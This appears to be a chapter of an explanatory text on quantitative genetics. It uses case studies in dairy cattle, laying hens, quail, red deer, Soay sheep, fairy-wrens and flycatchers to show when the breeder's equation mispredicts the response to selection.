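In Holsteins, the genetic correlation between milk yield and fertility seems to come from many genes. Ma and colleagues compared the DNA of selected and unselected cattle and found 234 regions that selection had changed. Of these, 125 contained or lay near genes with documented effects on fertility, but this is weak evidence because such genes are common and the regions are often long. There is stronger evidence in the effects of the variants themselves. Those that raised milk yield tended to lower pregnancy rate, more strongly in these regions than in the genome as a whole.

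The red dairy breeds of the Nordic countries provide a clearer case. Kadri, Sahana and colleagues (2014) searched the genomes of 10,099 bulls for variants affecting fertility and found the strongest signal on chromosome 12. In *A 660-Kb Deletion with Antagonistic Effects on Fertility and Milk Production*, they trace it to a deletion of about 660,000 DNA letters that removes four genes. One of them, *RNASEH2B*, is essential to mouse embryos. Cattle with one copy of the deletion are healthy, but embryos that inherit it from both parents die.

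To check this, Kadri and colleagues looked for living animals with two copies and found none, although a harmless variant this common would have produced about 80 among the 3,095 Finnish cattle alone. They also analysed about 3.2 million inseminations. When both the bull and the cow's father were carriers, pregnancies failed more often than in matings with non-carrier bulls, by about 2 percentage points at 35 days and 5 points at 150 days.

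The deletion kills embryos, yet 13% of Danish, 23% of Swedish and 32% of Finnish Red cattle carry it, because the same stretch of chromosome is associated with higher milk, fat and protein yields. A cow with one copy gives more milk, and an embryo dies only if it inherits two copies. If 32% of cattle are carriers and mating is random, both parents are carriers in about one mating in ten, and a quarter of the embryos from those matings die. That is only 2.6% of all embryos, so few farmers would have noticed the loss, and breeders who chose bulls for their daughters' milk kept favouring carriers.

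It is still unclear whether one gene causes both effects. Because the deletion is so large, Kadri and colleagues think it probably raises milk yield itself, but they cannot rule out a separate variant nearby. A small effect on protein yield remained after they accounted for the deletion, which favours a separate variant.

Standard models also capture the deletion's effect poorly, because they treat fertility as a sum of the parents' breeding values, whereas the outcome here depends on the combination of genes in the embryo. Other livestock carry similar variants. *Balancing Selection for Deleterious Alleles in Livestock* reports that about a quarter of Belgian Blue cattle carry a variant that gives extra muscle in one copy but causes a deformed tail and stunted growth in two.

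### The selection index

A breeder who wants more milk without losing fertility can rank animals by a weighted sum of their merit for both. The US index, Net Merit, estimates an animal's effect on lifetime profit:

Net Merit = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃ + …

Each u is the animal's predicted transmitting ability for a trait, which is half its predicted breeding value because an animal passes half its genes to each offspring. Each a is the trait's economic value, the extra profit from one more unit of the trait when the others in the index stay the same. In the 2025 version, a is $5.01 for a pound of fat and $6 for a point of daughter pregnancy rate (USDA, 2025).

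Suppose one bull transmits 60 pounds of extra fat and −3 points of pregnancy rate, and another transmits 55 pounds and +2 points. The first bull ranks higher on fat alone, but on these two terms of the index it scores about $283 and the second scores about $288.

The first Net Merit index, in 1994, had no fertility trait but included productive life, a measure of how long cows stay in the herd. Infertile cows leave early, and the genetic correlation between productive life and days open was −0.59. VanRaden and colleagues thought that selection for longevity might already have slowed the fertility decline. Daughter pregnancy rate was added to the index in 2003 and given more weight in 2006.

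The recovery is harder to measure than the fall. Guinan found minor improvement among bulls born after 2008 and a flat trend near zero among cows born after 2010. García-Ruiz and colleagues (2016) had reported much faster progress. From 2009, breeders could select young bulls on DNA markers without waiting for daughters' records, and the average age of Holstein bulls' parents fell from 7 years for sires and 4 for dams to about 2.5 for both. They estimated that yearly gains in traits of low heritability, such as fertility, rose up to fourfold. Guinan argues that their method represents elite breeding herds, not commercial ones. The earlier gains were also very small, so even a fourfold increase leaves them small. The revised 2026 evaluations show a clearer upward trend in Holstein pregnancy rate, so the old model probably understated the recovery.

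Selection on an index that maximises profit can slightly worsen one trait if the gain in another is worth more. USDA calculates that a decade of selection on its 2025 Net Merit index should raise breeding values by 1,537 pounds for milk and 2.2 points for cow conception rate, the share of inseminations that succeed, but lower them by 0.2 points for daughter pregnancy rate. Daughter pregnancy rate has only 2.1% of the emphasis in the index, against 31.8% for fat. USDA also publishes an index for grazing herds, which need cows to calve in season. In that index, a point of daughter pregnancy rate is worth $17.30, and selection should raise the rate slightly.

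All of this requires records of the second trait, and a trait of low heritability requires many. If a bull's daughters are the only source of information, the reliability of the evaluation is n/(n + k), where n is the number of daughters and k is (4 − h²)/h². Reaching a reliability of one half takes about 14 daughters for milk yield, but 99 for a fertility trait with a heritability of 0.04. A related trait can substitute for a while, as productive life did, but breeders can find out that the two traits are genetically correlated only if someone has recorded both, in the same animals or in their relatives. When the US fertility evaluation began, it drew on existing records of more than 40 million calvings going back to 1960.

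## Caged hens and quail: selecting the best individuals can lower the average

Selection for milk raised yield as forecast but harmed a second trait, fertility. When animals live in groups, selection can also fail on the trait the breeder is selecting. A hen's survival depends partly on whether her cage-mates peck her, and the tendency to peck is partly inherited. An indirect genetic effect is an effect of one animal's genes on another animal's trait. Cage-mates and pen-mates can have such effects, as a ewe does when her milk affects her lamb's weaning weight. R = h²S leaves these effects out because it assumes that selection does not change an animal's surroundings.

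### Griffing's formula

Griffing (1967), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups I*, extended the theory of selection to animals that affect one another. Let D be an animal's breeding value for its own trait and S its breeding value for the trait of each group-mate. (S here stands for "social", not the selection differential.) In a group of n animals, each animal's trait value is the sum of its own D, the S of each of its n − 1 group-mates, and effects that are not inherited.

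An animal's genes therefore affect the population's average once through its own trait and n − 1 times through its group-mates. Its total breeding value is D + (n − 1)S, and the response to selection is the covariance of this total with relative fitness. Suppose a breeder chooses the best individuals from groups of unrelated animals. Their own records reflect their D but not their S, so S changes only to the extent that it is correlated with D. With β as the selection gradient, the response is

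R = β[V_D + (n − 1)·Cov(D,S)]

The breeder's equation gives only the first part, βV_D. The second part is negative if animals that do well tend to harm their companions.

The herd in the earlier example has a β of 0.05, a V_D of 30 and a predicted gain of 1.5 kg. If its animals live in groups of 9 and Cov(D,S) is −5, Griffing's formula gives a change of 0.05 × (30 − 8 × 5) = −0.5 kg.

The offspring do inherit genes for 1.5 kg of extra weight. But selection also lowers the average S by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 kg, and every animal in the next generation has eight companions with this lower average S, which together reduce its weight by 2 kg. In the Price equation, this loss belongs to the second term, the change between parent and offspring, which arises here because selection has worsened the offspring's surroundings.

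With the same variances, a group of four would gain 0.75 kg, half the forecast, and a group of seven would gain nothing. This assumes that an animal's effect on each companion is the same whatever the group size. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues think that for most traits the effect per companion is probably smaller in larger groups (*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, 2014).

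Testing the candidates alone doesn't remove the problem, because a hen's record in a single cage reflects her D but not her S. Choosing the best layers and housing their daughters in groups can still lower the average. Griffing (1968), in *Selection in Reference to Biological Groups II*, showed that neither choosing individuals nor choosing whole groups guarantees an improvement when group size differs between selection and later use.

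### Muir's hens

Hens in cages pull out one another's feathers and sometimes kill their cage-mates. Egg producers usually limit the damage by trimming beaks and dimming lights. In 1982 William Muir of Purdue University began an experiment with White Leghorn hens that kept their beaks intact. As Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes, each sire family (hens with the same father) lived together in one cage, and Muir selected or rejected the family as a whole. The results changed greatly within four generations:

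| Yearly measure in group cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Eggs per hen housed includes the hens that died, and it is close to the number of days survived multiplied by the daily laying rate. If only survival had improved, it would have reached about 181, so survival accounts for about 90 of the 146 extra eggs. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

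By generation 6, mortality in the group cages matched the 9.1% among unselected control hens. But the control hens lived one to a cage, so the comparison doesn't measure how much mortality in group cages would have changed without selection. Some of the drop from 68% may be due to better conditions in later years.

A later trial fills this gap by comparing three stocks in the same kinds of cage. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (2014), a review from Purdue and the US Department of Agriculture, reports that in cages of 12, mortality at 58 weeks of age was 20% in Muir's selected line, 54% in the unselected control and 89% in a commercial strain. The difference between the control and the selected line is a better estimate of what group selection achieved than the fall over the generations. It is smaller than that fall, but still very large.

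The commercial strain came from the same stock as the other two, and its breeders had kept selecting it for productivity in single-bird cages. In single cages it laid more and heavier eggs than either of the others, and Muir's line came second. In cages of 12, Muir's line laid the most. Griffing's formula predicts this reversal if good layers tend to harm their cagemates. The reversal is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would give, though, because the company ran its own breeding programme under its own conditions. *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits*, a set of lecture slides, labels the commercial hens simply "individually selected", which makes the contrast look more like a controlled experiment than it was.

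The trial also used full light and intact beaks, so it probably exaggerated the losses a farmer would see. *Incorporation of competitive effects in breeding program to increase performance levels*, a patent application for related breeding methods, reports a test after four generations of selection. The selected line survived significantly better than the control when beaks were intact, but mortality did not differ significantly when two-thirds of the beak was removed.

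### Two experiments with quail

Muir then turned to Japanese quail, which are also aggressive and take only 12 weeks per generation. In an experiment published in 2005, Muir kept unrelated birds together in cages of 16 and compared two ways of selecting for weight at 43 days. One ranked birds on the standard estimate of breeding value, which ignores effects on cage-mates. The other estimated D and S separately and ranked birds on D + 15S. Ellen and colleagues report that weight fell slightly under the standard ranking. According to the lecture slides, mortality at the final hatch was 23.8% in that line and 3.4% in the line selected on D + 15S.

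Estimating S for every bird is difficult, so the next experiment tried a simpler remedy. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, used the standard ranking in two lines and changed only the housing. Cagemates in one line all had the same father, while cagemates in the other all had different fathers. They hatched chicks every three weeks and measured progress per "mini-generation", five of which make a full generation.

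Weight rose by 1.30 g per mini-generation (standard error 0.31) in cages of relatives and by 0.13 g (standard error 0.40) in random cages, or roughly 6.5 g and 0.65 g per full generation. From the tenth mini-generation on, 6.6% of birds in the cages of relatives died from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5% in random cages. A bad batch of vitamins made weights drop sharply in both lines in the sixth mini-generation, so it did not affect the comparison.

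Deaths also affected the weights, because a bird that died before weighing counted as 0 g, but this can explain only a small part of the result. Quail of this age weigh around 100 g, so a difference of 1.9 percentage points in mortality accounts for about 2 g of the roughly 20 g gap between the lines at the end of the experiment.

We can check Griffing's formula with the estimates behind the researchers' forecast, a V_D of 24.6 and a Cov(D,S) of −1.2. For 16 birds, the formula gives 24.6 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6, so the harm to cage-mates cancels almost three-quarters of the direct gain. With the selection the researchers applied, the formula predicts a gain of about 0.12 g per mini-generation, compared with 0.44 g from the breeder's equation.

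The observed 0.13 g is almost exactly Griffing's figure, but with a standard error of 0.40 it is compatible with both predictions. The stronger evidence comes from the cages of relatives, where the gain was three times what the breeder's equation predicts. Standard theory gives no reason why housing relatives together should help, and breeders normally avoid it because the effect of a good cage can then be mistaken for that of a good family. The gain was below the 1.8 g predicted by the theory with social effects, but not significantly.

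Ranking birds on D + 15S raised weight by only 0.52 g per mini-generation (standard error 0.25), less than simply changing the housing did. In theory, ranking on both effects is the best method if the breeder knows the variances and covariances exactly. Here the estimates were probably inaccurate, and selection changes the true values over time.

### Why relatives make a difference

When cage-mates are related, a hen with genes for pecking probably lives with sisters that have them too. The harm those genes do to others then lowers her own record, and the breeder is less likely to choose her. If r is the relatedness within groups, the response to choosing the best individuals becomes

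R = β{r·V_T + (1 − r)[V_D + (n − 1)·Cov(D,S)]}

V_T, the variance of total breeding values, is V_D + 2(n − 1)·Cov(D,S) + (n − 1)²·V_S, where V_S is the variance of S. V_T cannot be negative, so a high enough r always makes the response positive. If V_S is 2 in the herd that lost 0.5 kg, V_T is 30 − 80 + 128 = 78. In groups of half-siblings, r is 0.25, and the same selection gradient gives a response of 0.05 × (19.5 − 7.5) = +0.6 kg.

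V_T can be larger than the total variance of the trait. In the quail, V_T was about 223, while the variance in measured weight was about 165 in random cages, because each bird's small effect on a cage-mate adds up over 15 cage-mates. This could also explain why the realised heritability in the hen experiment was initially above 1. Heritability as the breeder's equation defines it cannot exceed 1, but the response to group selection also includes the improvement in the hens' companions.

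### Group selection or kinship

Evolutionary biologists disagree about how to describe such results. Some attribute them to kin selection, in which a gene spreads because its effects on relatives outweigh its harm to the individual carrying it. Others attribute them to group selection, in which whole groups succeed or fail. Critics of group selection argue that it works only if selection within groups is negligible, which they consider rare in nature. Muir met this condition by keeping or discarding entire families of hens. The experiment therefore shows that group selection can be powerful when a breeder imposes it, but provides little evidence about how common it is in the wild.

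It also cannot separate the two explanations, because the groups Muir selected were families. In the quail experiment the breeders selected individuals, but the standard ranking method also uses relatives' records, and in one line those relatives were the bird's cage-mates. Muir and colleagues calculate that each cage-mate's record therefore received 23% as much weight as the bird's own.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. Let g be the weight a breeder puts on each group-mate's record, from 0 for selecting individuals to 1 for selecting whole groups. When group-mates are unrelated, g affects the sign of the response exactly as relatedness, r, does when the breeder selects individuals. The lecture slides show that the accuracy of selection rises faster with r than with g, and Ellen and colleagues judge group selection efficient only when group members are sufficiently related. So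 which birds a breeder cages together matters at least as much as whether the breeder selects individuals or groups.

Choosing whole families also leaves fewer families to breed from, which speeds up inbreeding and the loss of genetic variance. Muir and colleagues recommend ranking individuals that live with relatives because it lessens this problem.

### How often it matters

*Indirect genetic effects increase the heritable variation available to selection* (Santostefano, Moiron and colleagues, 2025) combined published estimates from many studies. Including indirect effects increased heritability by 66% on average, though the effects varied widely between studies. They were strongest for behaviour, followed by reproduction and survival, and weaker for traits such as body form and physiology.

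Hens fit this pattern. *Plumage condition in laying hens* attributes 70–94% of the heritable variation in feather condition to birds' effects on one another.

Even when indirect effects are large, selecting the best individuals lowers the average only if Cov(D,S) is below −V_D/(n − 1), and in many populations it is not. In two purebred pig lines, *Selection for social genetic effects in purebreds increases growth in crossbreds* estimates the correlation between direct and social effects on growth at 0.00 and 0.07, with standard errors of about 0.1. Selecting the fastest-growing pigs in those lines should therefore not worsen the pigs' effects on each other's growth.

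The effect of selecting the best individuals can also depend on conditions. *Feed competition reduces heritable variation for body weight in Litopenaeus vannamei* reports that in whiteleg shrimp the correlation between direct and social effects was −0.93 when feed was restricted, but the covariance was close to zero when feed was ample. The estimates under restricted feed imply that the two parts of Griffing's formula nearly cancel, so selecting the heaviest shrimp would barely raise the average weight.

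Ordinary selection has worked in many breeding programmes, and the patent application argues from a simulation that strong competition must therefore be uncommon in them. The simulated animals lived in random groups of eight, and selection ignored their effects on one another. The average changed by −12.68 units per generation with strong competition and by +0.73 with weak competition. Griffing's formula gives the same signs, since its bracket is −130 in the first case and +8.5 in the second. The inference is reasonable for traits that have improved steadily, but it doesn't cover programmes that failed or went unreported. Animals may also compete little on a breeding farm and much more on a commercial one.

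In 1982, J. V. Craig reported an early, failed attempt to breed hens for tolerance of social stress. Craig later concluded that conditions had probably been too mild. The hens had trimmed beaks and plenty of space, so there was little chance to see which families would harm their cage-mates.

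## Red deer and Soay sheep: good feeding mistaken for selection

Muir chose which hens would breed, and so knew why some left daughters and others did not. A biologist watching wild deer sees only that stags with large antlers father more calves. The antlers may be the reason, since stags fight with them over females. Food may also be the reason, because a well-fed stag grows larger antlers and has more strength for fighting. Selection can then appear to favour large antlers even if the genes for them bring no advantage.

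### How food imitates selection

This is an environmental covariance, like the one in the herd on rich and poor ground. A stag that winters on better grass comes to the rut (the autumn mating season) with heavier antlers and fathers more calves, but the calves don't inherit the antler weight he gained from the grass. The selection differential S is still positive. Stags with the same father also resemble each other in antler weight, so h² is positive too, and the breeder's equation predicts heavier antlers.

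The mistake here is multiplying S by h², though both are correct. Heritability is the genetic share of the variance in antler weight, and the breeder's equation uses it as if it were also the genetic share of the covariance between antler weight and fitness.

If good ground is equally common among animals with high and low breeding values, the selection gradient is a weighted average of two slopes:

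β = h²β_A + (1 − h²)β_E

β_A is the genetic gradient, and β_E is the slope of relative fitness on all other differences in the trait. The breeder's equation forecasts a response of V_A β, while the genetic response is V_A β_A, so the forecast is too high by

V_A(1 − h²)(β_E − β_A)

For a given gap between the two slopes, this error is largest when the heritability is 0.5. It shrinks as heritability approaches 0, because there is hardly any response to predict, and as heritability approaches 1, because food hardly affects the trait.

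Rausher described this bias in 1992 and proposed comparing how fitness varies with measured trait values and with breeding values. Doing this in the wild requires decades of records on animals whose parents are known. Studies on two groups of Scottish islands have produced such records.

### Antlers on Rum

Researchers have individually followed the red deer in the north of the Isle of Rum since the early 1970s, and nobody culls deer inside the study area. According to the Rum red deer study's *Evolution and Genetics*, fieldworkers identify a calf's mother by seeing which female suckles it, and DNA samples identify the father. Where DNA is missing, they count back from the birth to the likely days of conception and check whose harem the mother was in. Most males father no calves, and a few father dozens.

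In *Antler Size in Red Deer* (2002), Kruuk, Slate and colleagues found that stags with larger antlers had more calves over their lives, whether or not the analysis corrected for body size. The standardised selection gradient was 0.44 (standard error 0.18), so a stag with antlers one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to have 44% more calves than average. The heritability of antler mass was 0.33 (standard error 0.12).

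These figures imply a gain of 0.33 × 0.44 = 0.15 standard deviations per generation if both parents were under the same selection. Only stags carry antlers, and they supply half of a calf's genes, so the predicted gain is about 0.07. A generation is about eight years, so the predicted gain over the nearly 30 years of the study is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Kruuk and colleagues found no evolutionary response.

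A change of that size would be easy to miss in a trait that varies a lot with age and conditions, so the missing trend is weak evidence by itself. It matters more that Kruuk and colleagues found no positive genetic correlation between antler size and fitness, and no tendency for stags with high estimated breeding values to leave more calves. The estimated breeding values were open to criticism because they absorb some of the environment's influence. As Morrissey and colleagues point out, this biases the result towards the non-genetic association. On Rum that association was positive, so the bias should have made antler genes look advantageous, but they did not. Kruuk and colleagues suggested that a stag's nutrition determines both the size of his antlers and his success in fights.

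Dobson, Pick and colleagues (2026), in *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*, analyzed antlers that stags shed between 1974 and 2020. Stags grow new antlers every year, so the same animal can be measured repeatedly. They divided the differences in antler weight by source and estimated a separate slope of yearly breeding success for each source.

| Source of the difference in antler weight | Slope | 95% interval |
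|---|---|---|
| All sources together | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Breeding values | 0.11 | −0.35 to 0.57 |
| Lasting non-genetic differences between stags | 0.94 | 0.57 to 1.30 |
| A stag's good and bad years | 0.50 | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| Good and bad years for all stags | 0.22 | −0.16 to 0.52 |

If heavier antlers themselves caused stags to sire more calves, the slopes should be about equal, except that the slope for differences between years should be near zero. A stag needs only heavier antlers than his rivals of the same autumn, so a year in which every stag grows heavy antlers should give none of them an advantage. The slope for breeding values should therefore be about equal to the slope for lasting non-genetic differences, but it is clearly lower, by 0.84 (interval 0.22 to 1.5).

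This finding depended on the pedigree. A model without it gave slopes of 0.64 between stags and 0.46 within a stag's life, close enough to look like straightforward selection on antlers.

Dobson and colleagues see two possible explanations. Heavier antlers may help stags sire more calves, while the genes for them do enough harm through some other trait to cancel the gain. In that case, something lasting in each stag's surroundings would also have to inflate the slope of 0.94. Alternatively, antler weight may have no effect, and a stag's condition may produce the whole association between antler weight and calves sired. In either case, they suspect the environmental cause is where a stag feeds in winter and spring, outside the study area. Observers often see the same males in the same places year after year, but the sightings are too haphazard to test the idea.

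Genes that make a stag successful may also make his daughters less successful as hinds. *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution* notes evidence from Rum of a negative genetic correlation between male and female fitness. That evidence doesn't concern antlers in particular, and its strength depends on how fitness is measured.

The new data rule out the equality that the breeder's equation requires. Antler genes could still give a worthwhile advantage, because the interval for the genetic slope is wide and the new data are consistent with an advantage of 0.5.

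### Calving dates on the same island

For birth dates in the same deer, the forecast roughly agreed with the genetic change. Hinds on Rum came to give birth 12.3 days earlier over the 45 years to 2016, according to a straight line fitted to all the records. In *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2019) examined how much of this change was genetic.

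Hinds that calved early had more calves over their lives. The selection differential was −1.37 days and the heritability 0.17, which gives a forecast of about a quarter of a day per generation, or −1.45 days over the whole period. Bonnet and colleagues then estimated the genetic change in three ways:

| Estimate over 45 years | Days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder's equation | −1.45 | −3.01 to −0.60 |
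| Trend in breeding values, allowing for a trend across years | −2.1 | −4.5 to 0.7 |
| Trend in breeding values, without that allowance | −2.4 | −4.9 to −0.2 |
| Genetic covariance with fitness | −4.9 | −10.6 to −0.7 |

All three estimates point to earlier births, and their intervals overlap widely with the forecast's. The agreement is loose, since the estimate from the genetic covariance is more than three times the predicted change. That estimate may be inaccurate because it assumes a smooth distribution of lifetime breeding success, whereas many hinds leave no calves. Drift could also have contributed. When Bonnet and colleagues simulated random genetic change in the same pedigree, 9% of the runs moved calving dates as far as the most conservative of the three estimates.

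Most of the 12-day change had causes other than selection, so comparing it directly with the forecast would have made the equation seem wrong by a factor of eight. Warmer weather around the rut accounted for about 1.4 days, and changes in the hinds' ages and recent breeding history for about one more. Around five days remained unexplained.

The equation probably works better for calving dates because good feeding is less likely to be mistaken for selection. Lasting differences between hinds made up 19% of the variance in calving date, and nearly all of that was genetic. Lasting effects of a hind's surroundings and effects of her mother each accounted for less than 1%. A hind that calves early year after year therefore does so mainly because of her genes. In stags, by contrast, lasting non-genetic differences had the steepest slope of all.

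Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that the match could still be partly luck. An unmeasured trait might have shifted the dates one way while drift shifted them back. Hunters also shoot some hinds that wander out of the study area. The forecast was −2.0 days among hinds that died naturally and +0.1 among those shot, so shooting may be slowing the change.

### Soay sheep on St Kilda

Larger Soay sheep on Hirta, in St Kilda, survive better and breed more, and their size is heritable. Yet the sheep have become smaller since researchers began tracking individuals in 1985. Morrissey and colleagues directly compared the breeder's equation with the genetic covariance between traits and fitness in this population.

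Each year the field team catches and tags most of the new lambs around Village Bay and takes tissue samples. Every August it recaptures a large part of the population for measurement, so many sheep have records from several years. The analysis covered the weight of 1,829 sheep and the length of the lower hind leg of 2,206. For rams only, it also covered the horn length of 878 and the scrotal circumference of 114.

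The researchers linked 4,373 lambs to their mothers by observation, and 2,253 lambs to their fathers using DNA markers and each ram's age and horn type. They accepted a father only if he had at least 80% of the statistical support, and average support was about 98%.

Morrissey and colleagues measured fitness as lifetime breeding success, the number of newborn lambs an animal produced over its life. They counted lambs born up to 2010 to sheep born between 1985 and 2002, and divided each sheep's total by the average for its sex. Only 506 of these 2,114 sheep had any recorded lambs.

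Because breeding was so unequal, the selection differentials were large, 7.5 kg for weight. Heritability was low, about 0.08 for weight after adjustment for age, year and mother, so the breeder's equation predicted a gain of 0.57 kg per generation. The table gives the predictions per generation for all four traits, with standard errors.

| Trait | Breeder's equation, one trait | Breeder's equation, four traits | Genetic covariance with fitness |
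|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | +0.57 ± 0.25 | +0.55 ± 0.32 | −0.01 ± 0.41 |
| Hind leg length (mm) | +1.58 ± 0.53 | +1.39 ± 0.82 | −1.09 ± 1.28 |
| Horn length (mm) | +12.2 ± 5.3 | +5.5 ± 4.4 | +12.6 ± 9.1 |
| Scrotal circumference (mm) | +1.6 ± 1.3 | +7.6 ± 2.1 | +4.9 ± 4.1 |

Both forms of the breeder's equation predict heavier sheep with longer legs. The genetic covariance predicts no change in weight and slightly shorter legs. This prediction fits the population's history much better, although part of the observed shrinking has causes other than genetic change.

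The forecasts for weight have such large standard errors that they do not clearly differ. Morrissey and colleagues therefore tested the assumption behind the equation, that the genetic and non-genetic gradients are equal. They fitted one model of trait and fitness in which the gradients could differ and another in which they had to be equal. If the second model fits the data much worse, the breeder's equation does not apply to that trait. The p-value, calculated from twice the difference in log-likelihood (a measure of fit), is the probability of a loss of fit at least this large if the gradients were really equal.

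The p-value for leg length was 0.0006, which is strong evidence. The p-value for weight was 0.048, which would be weak evidence alone, since it is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05 in one of three tests. For horn length the p-value was 1.000, so constraining the two gradients to be equal did not worsen the model's fit, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the gradients are equal. Scrotal circumference could not be tested because the model found practically no lasting non-genetic differences between rams in that trait.

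Dividing the published covariances by the matching variances gives rough estimates of the genetic and non-genetic gradients. An extra kilogram of body weight from lasting non-genetic causes was associated with an increase of about 0.9 in relative fitness, while an extra kilogram from breeding values was associated with no increase. For leg length, the non-genetic slope was about +0.17 per millimetre and the genetic slope about −0.06. For horn length, the two slopes were similar, at about 0.026 and 0.019 respectively.

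### One wrong gradient, several wrong forecasts

The forecast from all four traits did no better than single-trait forecasts for weight or leg length, although the two are related, and it did worse for horn length. If food inflates the selection gradient for weight by some amount e, the multivariate forecast for any other trait is wrong by e times its genetic covariance with weight, even if that trait is measured correctly.

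Scrotal circumference had a slightly negative selection gradient, but the four-trait forecast was a gain of 7.6 mm. Nearly all of this came from weight, which had a gradient of 0.436 and a genetic covariance with scrotal circumference of 16.2 (0.436 × 16.2 = 7.1 mm). If the gradient for weight reflects feeding rather than selection, most of the forecast gain is spurious. The standard error includes the uncertainty of the estimates but not this possibility, and it is the smallest, relative to the size of the forecast, of the twelve in the table. The covariance is also doubtful, as there were only 114 rams and it implies a genetic correlation of 1.13, when the maximum is 1.

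For horn length, the single-trait forecast of 12.2 mm almost equals the genetic forecast of 12.6 mm, while the four-trait forecast is only 5.5 mm. Morrissey and colleagues attribute the low four-trait forecast to leg length. Horns and legs have a weak negative genetic correlation (−0.18), so a spurious predicted gain in leg length wrongly lowers the forecast for horn length.

The published figures suggest that leg length is only a small part of the explanation, since its term in the equation is −19.0 × 0.018, or about −0.3 mm. A larger change comes from the gradient for horn length itself, which falls from about 0.019 per millimetre when the analysis covers only horns to 0.0087 when it includes the other traits. Heavy rams tend to have long horns, so the regression attributes to weight part of the effect it had attributed to horns. If weight is partly a stand-in for food, that attribution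 is mistaken, and only some of the effect moved to weight comes back into the prediction for horn length through shared genes. The breakdown is approximate, because the rounded terms add up to about 7 mm instead of 5.5 mm.

Either way, the calculation has carried an error in one trait over to another. Nobody knows the true response in horn length, and the genetic forecast has a standard error of 9.1 mm, so it is also consistent with 5.5 mm.

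### Fairy-wrens and the hatching season

No one measured the food that might explain the false signal in the deer or the sheep. Canberra's superb fairy-wrens are a useful second test because the analysis suggested a likely source of the signal. Hajduk and colleagues weighed nestlings at five to eight days old and recorded whether they were still alive four weeks after leaving the nest. About 60% survived to that point.

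Nest-mates share both a nest and genes, so the two influences are normally hard to separate. They are easier to separate in fairy-wrens because in 85% of nests at least one chick has a father from outside the pair, so chicks in the same nest often differ in how closely they are related. In the analysis, the nest accounted for 43% of the variance in nestling weight and breeding values for 17%. Survival was also heritable, at about 10% on the scale of the model, so the same genes could have affected both weight and survival.

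The genetic and non-genetic gradients do not appear to be equal. The genetic gradient was −0.025 (interval −0.19 to 0.107), and the non-genetic gradient was 0.137. The measured gradient was 0.108 (interval 0.036 to 0.187). With a heritability of 0.17, the weighted average of the genetic and non-genetic gradients is 0.17 × (−0.025) + 0.83 × 0.137 = 0.11, which agrees with the measured gradient.

The strongest links between weight and survival came from timing. Two-week periods of the breeding season with heavier nestlings also had better survival, with a correlation of 0.70. Across years the correlation was 0.56. A chick that hatches at a good time is heavier and more likely to live, but its offspring are no more likely than others to hatch at a good time.

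The evidence is weaker for the wrens' nestling weight than for the sheep's leg length. The measured gradient exceeded the genetic one in 96.1% of the statistical model's samples, just short of the usual standard. Nestling weight has not changed over the study, but the breeder's equation would have predicted a gain of only 0.17 × 0.108, or about 0.02 standard deviations per generation, from this episode of selection. A change that small would be hard to detect even if the prediction were right.

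Four weeks is also only part of a bird's life, and selection in later years could add to the change or cancel it. Hajduk and colleagues warn against applying the result to other species. Where young animals mostly die of starvation, body reserves may well save lives, so weight could be a real cause of survival.

### Forecasting without an explanation

None of the four genetic forecasts for the sheep differs significantly from zero, though the one for horn length comes closest (p = 0.074). One reason is that breeding values accounted for only 2.6% of the variance in the sheep's relative fitness, and a trait can share genes with fitness only to the extent that fitness varies genetically.

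The models also assumed that the variation in fitness left unexplained by the effects they included follows a bell curve. It does not, because three-quarters of the sheep left no recorded lambs. Morrissey and colleagues made the comparison as fair as they could by using models with the same assumption to estimate both sides of it, and they advise against using their standard errors for formal tests. Hajduk and colleagues could name at least two wild cases with clear evidence of a genetic covariance with fitness: calving dates on Rum and body size in snow voles.

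Even a precise forecast would not explain why size does not evolve in the sheep. As with the antlers, food may produce the whole association between size and fitness, or selection may be acting against another trait that shares genes with size. In the second case, the sheep should begin to evolve larger bodies if conditions changed and the selection against that trait eased. No such change would be expected if food explains the whole association.

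Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows, in *Estimating Uncertainty in Multivariate Responses to Selection*, propose a way to recover part of the explanation. They start from the genetic covariances with fitness, s_g, and work backwards to genetic selection gradients:

β_g = G⁻¹s_g

These gradients separate selection on a trait from selection on the other measured traits that share its genes, without the bias that food and other surroundings introduce. In the example, researchers grew 12 morning glory plants from each of 50 inbred lines in a field. The forecast from the genetic covariance was that the plants would end the season with 8.6 fewer leaves, although the gradient for final size was almost exactly zero. The forecast decrease came from selection for early flowering, which had a gradient of −0.099 per day, because genes for early flowering also make smaller plants. The genetic covariance between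 flowering time and final size was 88.4, and −0.099 × 88.4 is −8.75 leaves.

This analysis can still attribute selection to the wrong trait if it omits one that shares genes with the others, but the forecast of 8.6 fewer leaves would not change. Genetic differences are also much easier to detect among inbred lines grown side by side in replicate than in a pedigree of wild sheep.

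## Flycatchers and snow voles: genetic change hidden by a changing environment

On Rum, warmer weather and genetic change both moved calving earlier, so the observed trend exaggerated the genetic one. Genes and surroundings can also push a trait in opposite directions. The change in a population's average is a sum:

observed change = genetic change + environmental change

A biologist who weighs animals every year measures only the combined effect of genes and environment. In the dry-year example, the herd's average weight fell although its breeding values had risen. Biologists call this cryptic evolution, meaning genetic change that does not show in the observed average.

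### Collared flycatchers

A 20-year study of collared flycatchers, published in 2001, gave an early example. Fledglings' relative body weight, or condition, was heritable, and selection consistently favoured birds in better condition. Average condition should therefore have risen, but it fell. The researchers used an animal model to estimate each bird's breeding value and found that the average breeding value had risen over the same years.

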